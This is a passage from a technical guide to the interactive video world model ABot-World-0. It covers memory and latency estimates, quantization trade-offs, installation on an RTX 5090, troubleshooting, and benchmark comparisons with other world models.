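The table doesn't list two further measures separately. The first is module swapping, which the team adapted from FramePack, another video generator. The parts of the system don't all run at the same time. For example, the text encoder processes the prompt before the first chunk and is then idle until the prompt changes. The software can move an idle part to the computer's main memory, which frees space on the graphics card for something else.

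Swapping suits parts that are rarely needed. The DiT runs for every chunk, so reloading its 5 GB of 8-bit weights at 50 GB per second would add 100 milliseconds to each chunk, more than the decoder takes. The team says it limits transfers during the steps that determine the response time, but doesn't say which parts it moves or how much memory this saves.

### The bounded cache

The second measure is the fixed window of recent frames. Its effect on memory can be estimated from the dimensions of Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, which has 30 layers and uses 3,072 numbers for each key and each value. At 16 bits, one latent frame needs

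2 × 3,072 × 2 bytes × 30 layers × 880 tokens = 324 MB

and a chunk needs almost 1 GB. A full history would exhaust the card within seconds, and an hour at 16 frames per second would take about 4,700 GB. It would also slow the model down, because every new token would have more keys to compare. Samuel, Tzachor and colleagues, in *Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion and World Models with Temporal Cache Compression*, identify this growth in both memory and delay as a major bottleneck for streaming video models.

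Discarding the oldest frames, known as rolling eviction, prevents this growth. Chen and colleagues measured the same peak memory for videos of 16, 32 and 64 seconds in their own system, which also uses a sliding window.

The ABot-World Team also explored storing the cache with fewer bits but published no measurements. Chen and colleagues found that a 4-bit cache took up roughly 3.6 times less space and reduced their model's peak memory from 29.7 to 19.4 GB. Speed fell from 32.0 to 29.7 frames per second because the software has to convert the stored numbers back before using them. ABot-World-0 already fits on its card, so a smaller cache would mainly make room for a longer window. The student might need further training to use the longer window.

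### What 4-bit video loses

The configuration table lists speed and memory but not picture quality. The team calls FP8 its "quality-oriented" setting, which suggests that the 6-bit and 4-bit versions look worse, but it doesn't publish a quality score for any of them. Switching to MXFP4 adds 2.6 frames per second, with an unknown effect on picture quality.

The closest available evidence is from Chen and colleagues, who also started from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B. They tested 16-bit and 4-bit versions on VBench, an automatic test suite for generated video, and on a version of it for long videos:

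| Measure | 16-bit | NVFP4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short videos, total score | 85.06 | 84.51 |
| Short videos, match with the prompt | 78.63 | 76.81 |
| 60-second videos, consistency of the subject | 97.48 | 97.62 |
| 60-second videos, picture quality | 65.51 | 66.24 |
| 60-second videos, amount of motion | 60.62 | 45.88 |

Most scores hardly change, and individual frames look as good as before, but the amount of motion in long videos falls by a quarter. This matters for an interactive model, because a world that responds weakly to the keys is less useful even if each frame is sharp. The test used text prompts instead of key presses, so it doesn't show whether a 4-bit model also turns less when the user presses L.

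ABot-World-0 could lose more than this with MXFP4, which is coarser than the format Chen and colleagues used. They also trained their network with 4-bit arithmetic, which lets the weights adapt to the rounding. The ABot-World Team quantized its student after training and lists quantization-aware training as future work. But it quantized only the DiT's linear layers, so the two systems don't round the same things.

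Chen and colleagues also gained less speed from using fewer bits than their headline figure suggests. They report inference 1.84 times as fast, up from 24.8 to 45.7 frames per second, but they also cut the denoising steps from four to two. With four steps, the 4-bit weights alone gave 32.0 frames per second, a gain of 29%. Cutting to two steps lowered the total VBench score by a further 1.4 points, a larger drop than the 4-bit conversion caused.

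To compare precisions on ABot-World-0, a tester could run the same starting pictures and key sequences at FP8 and MXFP4, then measure sharpness, movement and the angle of each turn. Comparing the videos pixel by pixel wouldn't work, because slightly different rounding in the first chunk leads to a different scene a minute later.

### Where the time goes

The frame rates in the table are slightly lower than the two network times alone would give. For the default setting, the DiT and the decoder together take

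786.9 + 71.7 = 858.6 ms

and 12 frames in 858.6 ms would be 13.98 frames per second. The reported rate is 13.269, which corresponds to

12 / 13.269 = 904.4 ms per chunk

So about 46 milliseconds per chunk are spent outside the two networks. The same calculation gives 46 to 47 milliseconds for the other four working configurations.

The remainder probably covers tasks such as preparing inputs and copying finished frames. It can't include much of the DiT's quantized arithmetic, or it would shrink as the number of bits fell. If the DiT makes an extra pass to write each finished chunk into the cache, the DiT time almost certainly includes that pass.

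The close match also indicates that the DiT is idle while the decoder runs. Chen and colleagues avoid this by decoding one chunk on a second GPU while the first GPU denoises the next, which reduced the total time for a 16-second video from 23.8 to 15.9 seconds. ABot-World-0 would gain much less, because LightVAE takes only 8% of the time per chunk. Even if decoding overlapped perfectly with denoising, the default setting would reach 14.4 frames per second.

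### How long a key press takes

Throughput doesn't determine how quickly the picture responds. Suppose the software reads the keyboard only when it starts a chunk, and each chunk takes a time *T* to generate and decode. A key press first waits for the next chunk to begin, which takes a time *w* between zero and *T*. The new chunk then takes *T* to finish, so

delay = *w* + *T*

The delay ranges from *T* to 2*T*. If presses come at random moments, the average wait is half a chunk and the average delay is 1.5*T*. The table's frame rates give these values in seconds:

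| Setting | Shortest delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP8 with Fast-RoPE (default) | 0.90 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| MXFP6 | 0.85 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| MXFP4 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 1.52 |

The team defines the delay as the time from a key press until its chunk has been decoded and the first frame is available, but doesn't say whether the reported 1.2 seconds is an average, a best case or a single measurement. That figure lies between the averages for MXFP4 and MXFP6, so it is a plausible average for the fastest settings. At the default setting, only about a third of key presses would get a response within 1.2 seconds.

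The calculation assumes that the software reads the keys once per chunk, as YiYiXu's version does, but the lab's own interface may work differently. For example, it could record every key press during one chunk and apply the recording to the next. This would preserve the timing of short taps, which the network can represent, but with continuous playback every response would come about 2*T* after its key press, or 1.8 seconds at the default setting.

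These figures also cover only the time until the frame is available. A browser adds time to transfer and display it, and a player that holds one finished chunk in reserve to smooth playback adds up to another 0.9 seconds.

### What the delay means for a player

Mark Claypool and Kajal Claypool, in *Latency and Player Actions in Online Games* (2006), put the tolerable delay at about 100 milliseconds for first-person games, 500 milliseconds for games with a visible character and one second for strategy games. These figures are only a rough guide here because they cover network delay, which adds to the game's own response time. ABot-World-0's 1.2-second delay exceeds all three limits, and its two kinds of session correspond to the first two types of game, which have the stricter limits.

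A character walking at 1.5 metres per second covers two metres during the default setting's average delay, so if the user waits until a doorway is level with the character before pressing L, the character will turn after passing it. Releasing a key has the same delay. If the view turns at 30° per second, it turns about another 40° after the user releases L, and correcting the overshoot takes another second or more.

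Users can adapt by pressing and releasing keys early, but the delay is hard to learn because it varies by up to 0.9 seconds depending on when in a chunk they press the key. Slow exploration is still practical, but anything that needs aiming or quick reactions is not.

### Larger and smaller chunks

The most direct way to shorten the delay is to generate fewer frames at a time. For a rough estimate, take the default setting and assume that the two networks' time is proportional to the number of frames, while the other 46 milliseconds stay the same for every chunk:

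| Latent frames per chunk | Video frames | Time per chunk | FPS | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.33 s | 12.0 | 0.50 s |
| 3 (released model) | 12 | 0.90 s | 13.3 | 1.36 s |
| 6 | 24 | 1.76 s | 13.6 | 2.64 s |

On these assumptions, single-frame chunks would cut the delay by almost two thirds and lower the frame rate by only 9%. The real drop would be larger, because graphics cards work less efficiently on small batches and the decoder may have to reprocess earlier frames for each chunk. The ABot-World Team argues that larger chunks also make motion more coherent over short stretches. The team doesn't report speed or quality for any other chunk size.

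The student learned to denoise three latent frames together, so users can't simply change the chunk size. A single-frame version would probably need its own distillation. It looks worth testing, because in the Causal Forcing experiments described earlier, a student distilled to generate one latent frame at a time scored almost as well on quality as the three-frame version.

Chen and colleagues' model takes the opposite approach, with chunks of eight latent frames, or 32 video frames. With four denoising steps and 4-bit arithmetic, it runs at 29.7 frames per second, more than twice the rate of ABot-World-0's default, but each chunk takes 1.1 seconds to generate. If it read keyboard input once per chunk, the average delay would be about 1.6 seconds.

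## Installing and running the released model

Trying the model in a browser is the quickest way to find out whether a delay of a second or more is tolerable, and it doesn't require a graphics card. People who want to change the code or run long tests need the downloadable version.

| Route | Whom it suits | What it needs | Latest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABot-World Studio, at abot-world.amap.com | Curious visitors, people who want 3D scenes | A browser | Open for testing since July |
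| Hugging Face Space *abot-world-interactive* | People who want only the video model | A browser | The team linked to it in July |
| Reactor, a hosting service | Developers of web apps | An account and a key | Named as a host in July and August, missing from a November list |
| The lab's code with its local interface | Owners of an RTX 5090 | Linux and some command-line experience | Public since July |
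| YiYiXu's Diffusers version | Programmers who want repeatable sessions | Python and a special branch of the library | Public in August |

A team member posted the link to the Space in a comment on the Hugging Face page for *ABot-World-0*. Neither the Studio nor the Space is known to have shut down, but it is unconfirmed whether either was still running in early December 2026. Spaces can go to sleep when nobody uses them, so one that doesn't respond at first may only need a restart.

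Reactor is the least certain way to run the model. API Evangelist's *Reactor*, a profile from July, describes a service in public beta that runs video models on its own GPUs and streams the result to apps. 钟 reported in July that the ABot-World models were available there, and Amap repeated this for ABot-World-0 in August. But the July profile doesn't list ABot-World-0, and neither does TanStack's *Reactor*, a guide for web developers that listed seven world models in November, though both include LingBot-World 2.0. Lists by outsiders can be incomplete, so it is safer to check Reactor's own catalogue before planning an app around the model. Reactor also notes that each model has its own commands, so code that steers LingBot-World may not work with ABot-World-0.

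### Installing the lab's version

AMAP CV Lab tested the installation on Ubuntu 22.04 with CUDA 13.3 and an RTX 5090. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics cards. The command `nvidia-smi` shows the newest CUDA version that the installed driver supports. If that version is below 13.3, updating the driver before installation may prevent problems. The model files need up to 35 GB of disk space, and the Python packages need several more GB.

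1. Clone the repository `amap-cvlab/ABot-World` from GitHub and open its folder in a terminal.
2. Create a separate Python environment with `conda create -n aworld python=3.12` and switch to it with `conda activate aworld`.
3. Install the packages with `pip install -r requirements.txt`.
4. Install Hugging Face's download tool with `pip install -U huggingface_hub`. Then run `hf download acvlab/ABot-World-0-5B-LF`, adding the option `--local-dir` followed by `./checkpoints/ABot-World-0-5B-LF`. Alibaba's site ModelScope has the model too, which helps where Hugging Face is slow or blocked.
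5. Check that the download folder contains the five items in the table below.
6. Start the local interface with `bash web_client/run.sh`. On a computer with several graphics cards, put `CUDA_ID=0` in front of the command to choose the first one.

| File or folder | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| `diffusion_pytorch_model.safetensors` | The retrained DiT |
| `Wan2.2_VAE.pth` | The full VAE |
| `taew2_2.pth` | The small decoder |
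| `models_t5_umt5-xxl-enc-bf16.pth` | The text encoder |
| `google/umt5-xxl/` | The tokenizer, which splits the prompt into pieces for the text encoder |

The software reads the paths to these files from `configs/long_forcing_dmd.yaml` and `configs/default_config.yaml`. Anyone who stores the weights on another drive has to change the paths in both. The distilled weights are already merged into the DiT file, so there is nothing else to download.

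The interface uses Gradio, a Python library that gives a program a web page. Gradio serves the page from the user's computer and normally prints its address in the terminal.

If the packages fail to install, *WorldArena Conda 环境包* provides a ready-made environment for ABot-World on 64-bit Linux PCs. It doesn't include the weights or the lab's code, so steps 1 and 4 are still necessary. Its makers tested it by unpacking it in a new folder and checking that the program's imports or help command worked, which is a much weaker test than generating video. The accompanying checksums can confirm that a download is intact, but not that this third-party software is safe.

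### Which precision you get

The model card doesn't explain how to choose a precision, and it is unclear whether the public code offers all four precisions that the ABot-World Team measured or whether it starts in FP8, the team's default. The code probably includes some low-bit option, because the card credits AngelSlim and LightX2V, two projects with tools for quantizing models. The first place to look for a setting is `default_config.yaml`.

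The easiest way to check whether the model is running in FP8 or 16-bit precision is by its frame rate. On an RTX 5090, it is probably using FP8 at about 13 frames per second and 16-bit precision at about 9. Memory use is a poor way to tell, because peak use in the team's FP8 version with Fast-RoPE and its 16-bit version differed by at most 1.3 GiB.

### Choosing the pictures and the prompt

The starting picture should be 1280 × 704 pixels. Scaling a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 1280 × 720 and cropping eight lines from the top and eight from the bottom gives this size. For a third-person session, a picture that shows the character from behind is the safest choice, because this is the usual view in the games that supplied most of the training video.

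Like the training captions, the prompt should describe the place, the weather, the light and any notable events, and leave out camera movement. Naming the viewpoint may help, since the keys don't specify it. For example, the prompt for the team's day-long session with the white-haired hunter begins with "Third-person dark fantasy gameplay scene".

In YiYiXu's example, the whole prompt is `| unknown |`. This is probably the marker that identified the source game in the training captions, with `unknown` meaning no particular game. A reasonable first attempt is to keep the marker and add a description after it.

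The five character pictures must agree with each other and with the starting picture. A user with only one photo of a character will have to draw or generate the other views, and can easily swap left and right. For example, a bag on the character's left hip in the front view must also be on the left hip in the back view, so it appears on the opposite side of the picture. Otherwise the network has conflicting pictures to use when the character turns around.

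A first-person session has no character to show, but YiYiXu doesn't say whether the Diffusers version works without the five pictures.

### Using the Diffusers version

The Hugging Face pages for both versions begin with a code example that will not produce an interactive session, because it passes the model only a picture and a prompt, with no key presses. The site generates this example automatically for models labelled as Diffusers models. On the lab's page, the example will probably fail to load the model, because the files listed on the model card don't include the index that the Diffusers loader needs.

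The example that works is further down YiYiXu's page. It uses the `ModularPipeline` class and, as of August, required the `abot-world-modular` branch of the diffusers library. The developers may have merged the branch since then. If Python can't import `ABotWorldTransformer3DModel` from the latest version of diffusers, the branch is still necessary.

The keys go in as a list with one entry per chunk, which Diffusers calls a block. This sequence covers 12 chunks:

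```python
#           W  A  S  D  I  J  K  L
ahead    = [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]
curve    = [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1]
still    = [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]
look_l   = [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0]
back     = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]

actions = [ahead]*4 + [curve]*2 + [still] + [look_l]*2 + [back]*3
```

At 12 frames per second, the character walks forward for four seconds, walks in a curve to the right for two, stands still for one, looks left for two and then walks backwards for three. In many third-person games, the S key makes the character turn and walk towards the camera. If ABot-World-0 has learned to do this, the last three seconds also test whether it uses the front reference picture.

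Passing the complete list at the start produces a finished video rather than a live session. To steer while the model runs, a programmer has to call the pipeline's `loop_step` once per chunk and write the current keys into its state between calls. The separate `stream` function outputs each finished chunk as latent frames, which a program has to decode to show the video live.

The example may not fit on an RTX 5090. It loads the whole pipeline onto the graphics card at 16 bits, including the text encoder (about 11 GB) and the DiT (another 10 GB), and it uses the full Wan2.2 VAE instead of the small decoder. The ABot-World Team's own 16-bit version with the full VAE ran out of memory on this card. YiYiXu doesn't name the card used for the conversion. The simplest fix is to let Diffusers keep idle parts, such as the text encoder, in the computer's main memory.

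### Finding a natural playback speed

The keys determine how far the view moves from one frame to the next, so the speed of movement depends on the playback rate. Playing the same video at 16 frames per second instead of 12 makes every walk and turn a third faster.

Nobody has published the frame rate at which the motion looks natural. YiYiXu saves video at 12 frames per second without explaining the choice, the lab advertises 16, and the base model normally runs at 24. The ABot-World Team recorded its game footage at 30, but doesn't give the frame rate of the clips used in training.

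A walking character provides a rough measurement. Adults take about 1.8 steps per second at a normal pace, so

natural frame rate ≈ 1.8 × frames per step

If ten steps take 70 frames, the natural rate is about 13 frames per second, and if they take 90 frames, it is about 16. This only works if the character is walking, but many game characters jog by default. Counting steps in several scenes will also show whether the model keeps a constant pace.

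Slow generation only delays a saved video, but in a live session it makes the player run out of frames. With the default FP8 version, playback at 16 frames per second would freeze for about 0.15 seconds after every chunk, while playback at 12 would be smooth. The 16-bit version takes 1.32 seconds per chunk, so playback would stutter even at 12. Slowing playback to 9 frames per second would hide the stutter, but the character would appear to move in slow motion.

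### When something goes wrong

There are almost no public reports from users. None has turned up about other graphics cards, Windows, memory errors, characters that change or keys that have no effect, though the GitHub issue tracker may contain some. Reports may be scarce because few people have tried the model. In late August, Hugging Face listed 64 downloads of the Diffusers version in the previous month. The causes and remedies below are therefore based on how the software works, not on reported cases.

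| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out of memory in the Diffusers version | The whole pipeline is on the card at 16 bits | Keep idle parts in main memory, or use the lab's code |
| Out of memory in the lab's code | Another program is using the card, or the precision is not FP8 | Close the other program and check the settings file |
| Python can't find the ABot-World class | The installed diffusers library lacks the ABot-World code | Install the special branch |
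| All keys are ignored | The code is the automatic example, or the browser page doesn't have the keyboard focus | Pass an `actions` list, or click on the video first |
| Short taps are ignored | The software reads the keys only once per chunk | Hold the key for at least a second |
| The character's face or clothes change | Reference pictures are missing, mismatched or in the wrong order | Supply five matching views in the order head, left, right, front, back |
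| The video freezes briefly again and again | Playback is faster than generation | Lower the playback rate |

Whether another Nvidia card can run the model depends first on its memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, which should be enough for the default configuration's peak of 19.3 GiB. It supports 8-bit arithmetic but lacks hardware support for MXFP6 and MXFP4, so it would run the FP8 version more slowly than an RTX 5090. A 16 GB card has almost no memory to spare, since the leanest configuration without the 6-bit and 4-bit formats peaked at 15.9 GiB. The ABot-World Team lists support for more consumer hardware as future work.

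Windows users face a different problem because the launch script is written for a Linux shell and the faster rotation code uses Triton, which officially supports only Linux. The most promising option is Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows, though no successful attempt is known. A comment in the automatic code example suggests a setting for Apple devices, but it is generic too and doesn't mean that ABot-World-0 runs on a Mac.

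### ABot-World Studio and saved 3D scenes

The Studio combines ABot-World-0 with its sister model for 3D scenes, ABot-3DWorld 0. 钟 points out that interaction with an interactive video ends once the video is generated, whereas users can save 3D scenes and share them in a public library. According to Gasgoo, the Studio can export video and Gaussian-splatting files.

Both models can start from text or a single picture, but the 3D model does much more work before anyone can walk around. *ABot-3DWorld 0* describes four steps:

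1. The software turns the input into a 360° panorama and a cloud of points that gives the shape of the space.
2. A planning program uses the points to work out where a camera can go, and a vision-language model picks out places worth visiting.
3. A video model with 14 billion parameters generates a panoramic video along that route, with the points as a guide.
4. A reconstruction program turns the video into a Gaussian-splatting scene, sharpens it and repairs parts that don't match between views.

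The system also produces a collision mesh, a simplified copy of the solid surfaces. Software can use this mesh to stop a visitor at every wall, which ABot-World-0 can't guarantee. Portals connect separate 3D scenes, so a visitor can walk from one to another.

A 3D scene is the better choice when the place has to stay the same. Someone planning a film shot, for example, may need to see the same blue door from three angles and send the scene to a colleague. A 3D scene also responds faster, because the computer only has to draw the existing scene from a new angle.

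*ABot-3DWorld 0* reconstructs what is shown in several photos or a video of a real place, but when given only one photo, it generates whatever was outside the frame. A scene made from a single picture of a living room therefore doesn't reliably show what the real kitchen looks like.

ABot-World-0 is a better choice than ABot-3DWorld 0 for a controllable character, moving water, footprints in snow or a walk with no fixed boundary. ABot-3DWorld 0 was trained on static 3D scenes and on videos in which only the camera moves.

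ABot-3DWorld 0 accepts video, so a user could save a session of exploring a street in ABot-World-0 and try turning it into a 3D scene. Nothing indicates that the Studio does this automatically. A short clip in which the camera moves steadily in one direction would be most likely to work. If the user walked around the block and the model generated a different street on their return, the reconstruction program would receive two incompatible versions of the same place.

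## Comparing it with other world models

As of early December 2026, only two teams outside AMAP CV Lab are known to have published scores for ABot-World-0. It came last of four models in one test and fourth of six models of its size in the other. Each paper presents a competing method. Both teams include people from other parts of Alibaba, Amap's parent company, so neither is fully independent of it.

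### Short clips on WorldScore

Fang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders*, used WorldScore, a benchmark that rates generated worlds on ten measures. They compared ABot-World-0 with Matrix-Game 3.0, the January version of LingBot-World and their own system, CoDeR. These are six of the ten measures and the overall average:

| Measure | ABot-World-0 | Matrix-Game 3.0 | LingBot-World | CoDeR |
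| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera control | 92.5 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 98.9 |
| Match with the description | 76.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 98.4 |
| 3D consistency | 80.6 | 81.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Subjective quality | 40.0 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 69.1 |
| Accuracy of motion | 50.3 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 82.8 |
| Amount of motion | 26.9 | 24.8 | 27.9 | 84.9 |
| Average of all ten | 69.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 87.9 |

ABot-World-0 follows camera instructions slightly better than LingBot-World does, but its pictures look worse. Almost half of the gap between their average scores comes from subjective quality, an automatic estimate of how good the pictures look. Without that measure, ABot-World-0 would still be last at 72.5, but closer to the other two, and Matrix-Game 3.0 (75.9) would move just ahead of LingBot-World (75.8).

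CoDeR's large lead is less informative because CoDeR is a different kind of system. In CoDeR, GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model from OpenAI, writes the world as a program with plain 3D shapes, and a video model then adds visual detail to them. The program stores the position of every wall, which makes accurate camera movement much easier. The order of the other three models is more useful, since Fang and colleagues have no obvious stake in it.

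The CoDeR paper also includes a test in which the camera turns a full circle in a scene with the words "Coding World System" on a wall. ABot-World-0's picture degraded severely, Matrix-Game 3.0 lost the words, and LingBot-World repeated frames instead of following the turn. This is a single example, chosen to demonstrate CoDeR, so it doesn't show how often ABot-World-0 fails this way. A full turn is one of the first things a user is likely to try, and anyone with the model can repeat the test by holding the L key with several different starting pictures.

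The paper doesn't give the length of the clips or the precision at which ABot-World-0 ran. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says WorldScore's clips are usually about 2 to 10 seconds long. Ten seconds at 16 frames per second is only 13 chunks, so the test barely measures the long-session stability that LongForcing is meant to provide.

### Navigation on WBench

*World-in-Context* compares ABot-World-0 with other models built on Wan2.2-TI2V-5B and with some larger ones. The test, WBench, has 289 cases and 1,058 instructions. The team followed WBench's official scoring rules but doesn't report clip lengths. Zhou and colleagues put the benchmark's clips at about 10 to 45 seconds.

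| Model | Parameters | Response to controls | Consistency | Physics | Navigation average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan2.2, the shared base | 5B | 65.4 | 86.4 | 52.3 | 69.1 |
| YUME 1.5 | 5B | 71.4 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| ABot-World-0 | 5B | 84.0 | 79.5 | 61.7 | 74.7 |
| DreamX-World | 5B | 78.6 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 75.0 |
| Zing-0.5 | 5B | 84.2 | 88.5 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
| *World-in-Context* | 5B | 86.0 | 87.2 | 72.3 | 81.5 |
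| LingBot-World 2.0 | 14B | 82.8 | 86.5 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| EchoWM | 22B | 86.6 | 89.8 | 70.6 | 81.6 |

The average also includes picture quality and how well the video matches the described setting.

ABot-World-0 responds well to controls, which its training concentrated on. It follows them better than LingBot-World 2.0, which is nearly three times its size, and almost as well as Zing-0.5. It does less well on consistency and physics. Its consistency score is even lower than the base model's, though the comparison slightly favors the base model, because a video that barely follows the controls has fewer chances to become inconsistent.

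The way ABot-World-0 adds key presses to the picture probably isn't the main reason for its lower average. *World-in-Context* trained a copy of that method on the same base model with up to 125,000 navigation clips, and the copy scored 80.3. The paper's own method, which uses separate tokens for controls, scored about one point higher when both methods received the viewpoint, actions and camera path, but had no advantage with the camera path alone. So most of the gap between 74.7 and 81 must come from something else, such as the training data or the conversion to a fast causal model.

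Causal generation alone needn't lower a model's score much. The paper's main model generates whole clips at once, but its causal version still scored 81.2. The paper gives no frame rate, so it is unclear whether the causal version can run in real time on a desktop GPU.

WBench also tests switching between first and third person during a video. ABot-World-0 succeeded 9.4% of the time. Nearly all the percentages in that column are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that it succeeded in three of 32 test cases. A low score is unsurprising because ABot-World-0 has no key for changing the viewpoint.

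About a quarter of the rival model's navigation clips came from the ABot-World-Explorer dataset, which the team lists among "open-source video datasets". Some of the footage behind ABot-World-0 may therefore be available after all, at least to other groups at Alibaba.

### Tests that leave it out

Three comparisons of world models leave out ABot-World-0, although an author of one of them, *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), works at Amap. *WorldExam* includes 20 models. *WorldMemBench* tests how well nine models remember people, objects and places, and *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems with a physics simulator.

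*WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes ABot-World-0-5B-LF among the 270 generative models that its software runs through a common interface. It marks the model as "Runner verified", which means that a documented example ran from start to finish. All 270 models have this mark and ABot-World-0 has no score, so the entry is evidence only that the model runs outside its developers' lab. The software could save work for someone planning a comparison, because it keeps each model's own controls and records the settings of every run.

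In *WorldMemBench*, Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-World 2.0 with three ways of using its history: all earlier frames, recent frames plus older ones that show the area now in view, or recent frames only. ABot-World-0 also uses only recent frames, so the comparison is relevant to its scene memory.

| History available | Person's face on return | Object's appearance on return | Scene's appearance on return | Seconds per video |
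| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All frames | 0.534 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 322 |
| Recent and relevant | 0.547 | 0.531 | 0.687 | 263 |
| Recent only | 0.392 | 0.426 | 0.610 | 260 |

Using only recent frames lowered every memory score in the table. Adding relevant older frames recovered most of the loss, took almost no extra time, and required no new training. A similar change might help ABot-World-0, with old frames stored in the computer's main memory, but its student model was trained with a short window and might need further training to use them. The software would also have to estimate where the camera is pointing.

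### Why the rankings disagree

Matrix-Game 3.0 and the January version of LingBot-World appear in several of these tests, and neither wins consistently:

| Test | Matrix-Game 3.0 | LingBot-World |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WorldScore, average | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| *WorldExam*, camera control | 76.4 | 58.2 |
| *WorldExam*, general visual measures | 68.3 | 82.5 |
| *WorldMemBench*, person's face on return | 0.483 | 0.393 |
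| *WorldMemBench*, events that continue out of view | 0.046 | 0.808 |

Matrix-Game 3.0 follows the camera controls more accurately and keeps faces more consistent over time. LingBot-World produces better-looking video and is far more likely to start an event, such as a cup filling with water, and continue it while the camera points elsewhere. An overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each skill gets.

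The scoring rules matter just as much. LingBot-World's camera control scores 90.5 on WorldScore in the test by Fang and colleagues, but 58.2 in *WorldExam*. *WorldExam* halves the rotation part of the score when the average error is 7.5° and reduces it to zero at 15°. It also fails a move completely if the move is much too small or goes the wrong way. A more lenient rule would give the same video a much higher score.

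Camera movement and character movement are also separate skills. Yang and colleagues keep them in separate tracks and leave Matrix-Game 3.0 out of the character track because it doesn't support character control. A single average would either count the missing skill as a failure or ignore it. ABot-World-0 lets users steer a visible character, so tests that only move the camera miss one of its advantages.

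Memory tests also have to allow for a camera that doesn't return exactly to its starting position. If the camera turns 80° away from a shop and only 60° back, the shop is still partly out of view, and simply comparing the first and last frames would make this look like forgetting. *WorldExam* therefore looks for the frame in which the camera came closest to its starting position. This matters for ABot-World-0 because pressing L and then J for equal times doesn't guarantee equal turns.

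Clip length probably affects ABot-World-0 more than most models. The longest benchmark clips, in the lab's own WorldRoamBench, last 60 seconds. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that CoDeR's video visibly degrades at around 5,000 frames, whereas a day-long ABot-World-0 session has more than a million frames. A model that wins easily on short clips could lose to the last-place model after ten minutes, but nobody has published a comparison at that length.

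### Speeds on different hardware

A frame rate depends on the model, the graphics card and the software settings. Developers often measure it on data-centre cards, and you can't convert their figures to RTX 5090 frame rates with a fixed factor.

Nvidia's H20, for example, is a data-centre card made for the Chinese market. It has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the RTX 5090, and moves data more than twice as fast. But it does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with roughly 210 trillion for the RTX 5090, and has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. A small model that spends most of its time on arithmetic could therefore run faster on the RTX 5090, while a model too large for the RTX 5090's memory might run only on the H20.

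Results from several cards are even harder to convert to a single-card figure. If four cards produce 48 frames per second, one card won't necessarily produce 12. A single card avoids the time spent moving data between cards, but it may not have enough memory for the model. The delay after a key press also doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of cards. When one card denoises while another decodes, frames come out more often, but each frame still has to pass through both stages.

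The settings can make an even larger difference. LingBot-World 2.0 has a headline speed of 60 frames per second, but in the memory experiment above, it took an average of 322 seconds to produce one video with its full history. Videos in that benchmark last about 20 to 35 seconds, so it ran at least nine times slower than real time. The two figures probably come from different versions, hardware or numbers of denoising steps, so both could be correct. A measurement on the buyer's own card, at the quality they intend to use, would be more useful.

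### The main alternatives

The speeds in this table come from the developers, and only the ABot-World-0 figure is for an RTX 5090. A dash means no reliable figure was available.

| Model | Access | Parameters | Resolution and speed | Controls | Scene memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABot-World-0 | Public weights | 5B | 1280 × 704 at 13.3 FPS by default | Eight keys, for a camera or a visible character | Recent frames only |
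| Zing-0.5 | Tian and colleagues have run it | 5B | – | Actions and text | – |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Public weights | 5B | 720p at up to 40 FPS | Movement and camera, no visible character in *WorldExam* | Built-in long-term memory, mixed results |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | Public weights | 14B | 720p at 60 FPS | Movement, other actions and text | Moderate in *WorldMemBench* |
| Genie 3 | Google's Project Genie service | Not published | 720p at 24 FPS | Movement and text | About a minute, according to Google DeepMind |
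| Waypoint-1.5 | Public | – | – | First-person camera, no text | – |

Google DeepMind gave its figures for Genie 3 when it announced the model in August 2025, and the current service may differ.

Happy Oyster, another Alibaba world model, isn't in the table. Tian and colleagues list it among the models they have run, but none of the outside tests above includes a score for it, and it has no confirmed size or speed.

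No model leads on every benchmark. On WBench, *World-in-Context* has the highest navigation average of the 5-billion-parameter models, narrowly ahead of Zing-0.5, which came out about two months after ABot-World-0. HY-WorldPlay, an 8-billion-parameter model, scores highest for memory of static scenes in *WorldMemBench*. CoDeR has the highest WorldScore average of the four models tested. When Fang and colleagues published the CoDeR paper, they had promised to release the model's code and weights but had not yet done so.

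### Exploring worlds at home

ABot-World-0 is a reasonable first choice for someone who already owns an RTX 5090 and wants to walk their own character through invented places. It accepts pictures of the character as input, its speed on that card is documented, and a session can continue for hours. The user has to accept a delay of more than a second, and streets may change once they leave the window of recent frames.

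Zing-0.5 is the obvious alternative to test alongside ABot-World-0. The two models respond to controls about equally well on WBench, but Zing-0.5 scored nine points higher on consistency and twelve points higher on physics. Its weights should fit on the same card at 8 bits, because the two models have the same base, but its speed in that setup has not been measured. If it runs at 13 frames per second or more, there would be little reason to prefer ABot-World-0 for short sessions.

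Waypoint-1.5 suits a user who only wants a first-person view and doesn't need to describe the scene in words. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it kept the scene in view throughout and produced the smoothest shadows of the six models tested. However, the shadows of different objects implied sun directions that differed by an average of 98°, though a player strolling through a landscape may never notice.

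People without a powerful card should begin with a hosted service, and try the browser version before buying an RTX 5090 just for ABot-World-0.

### Designing a game in which places persist

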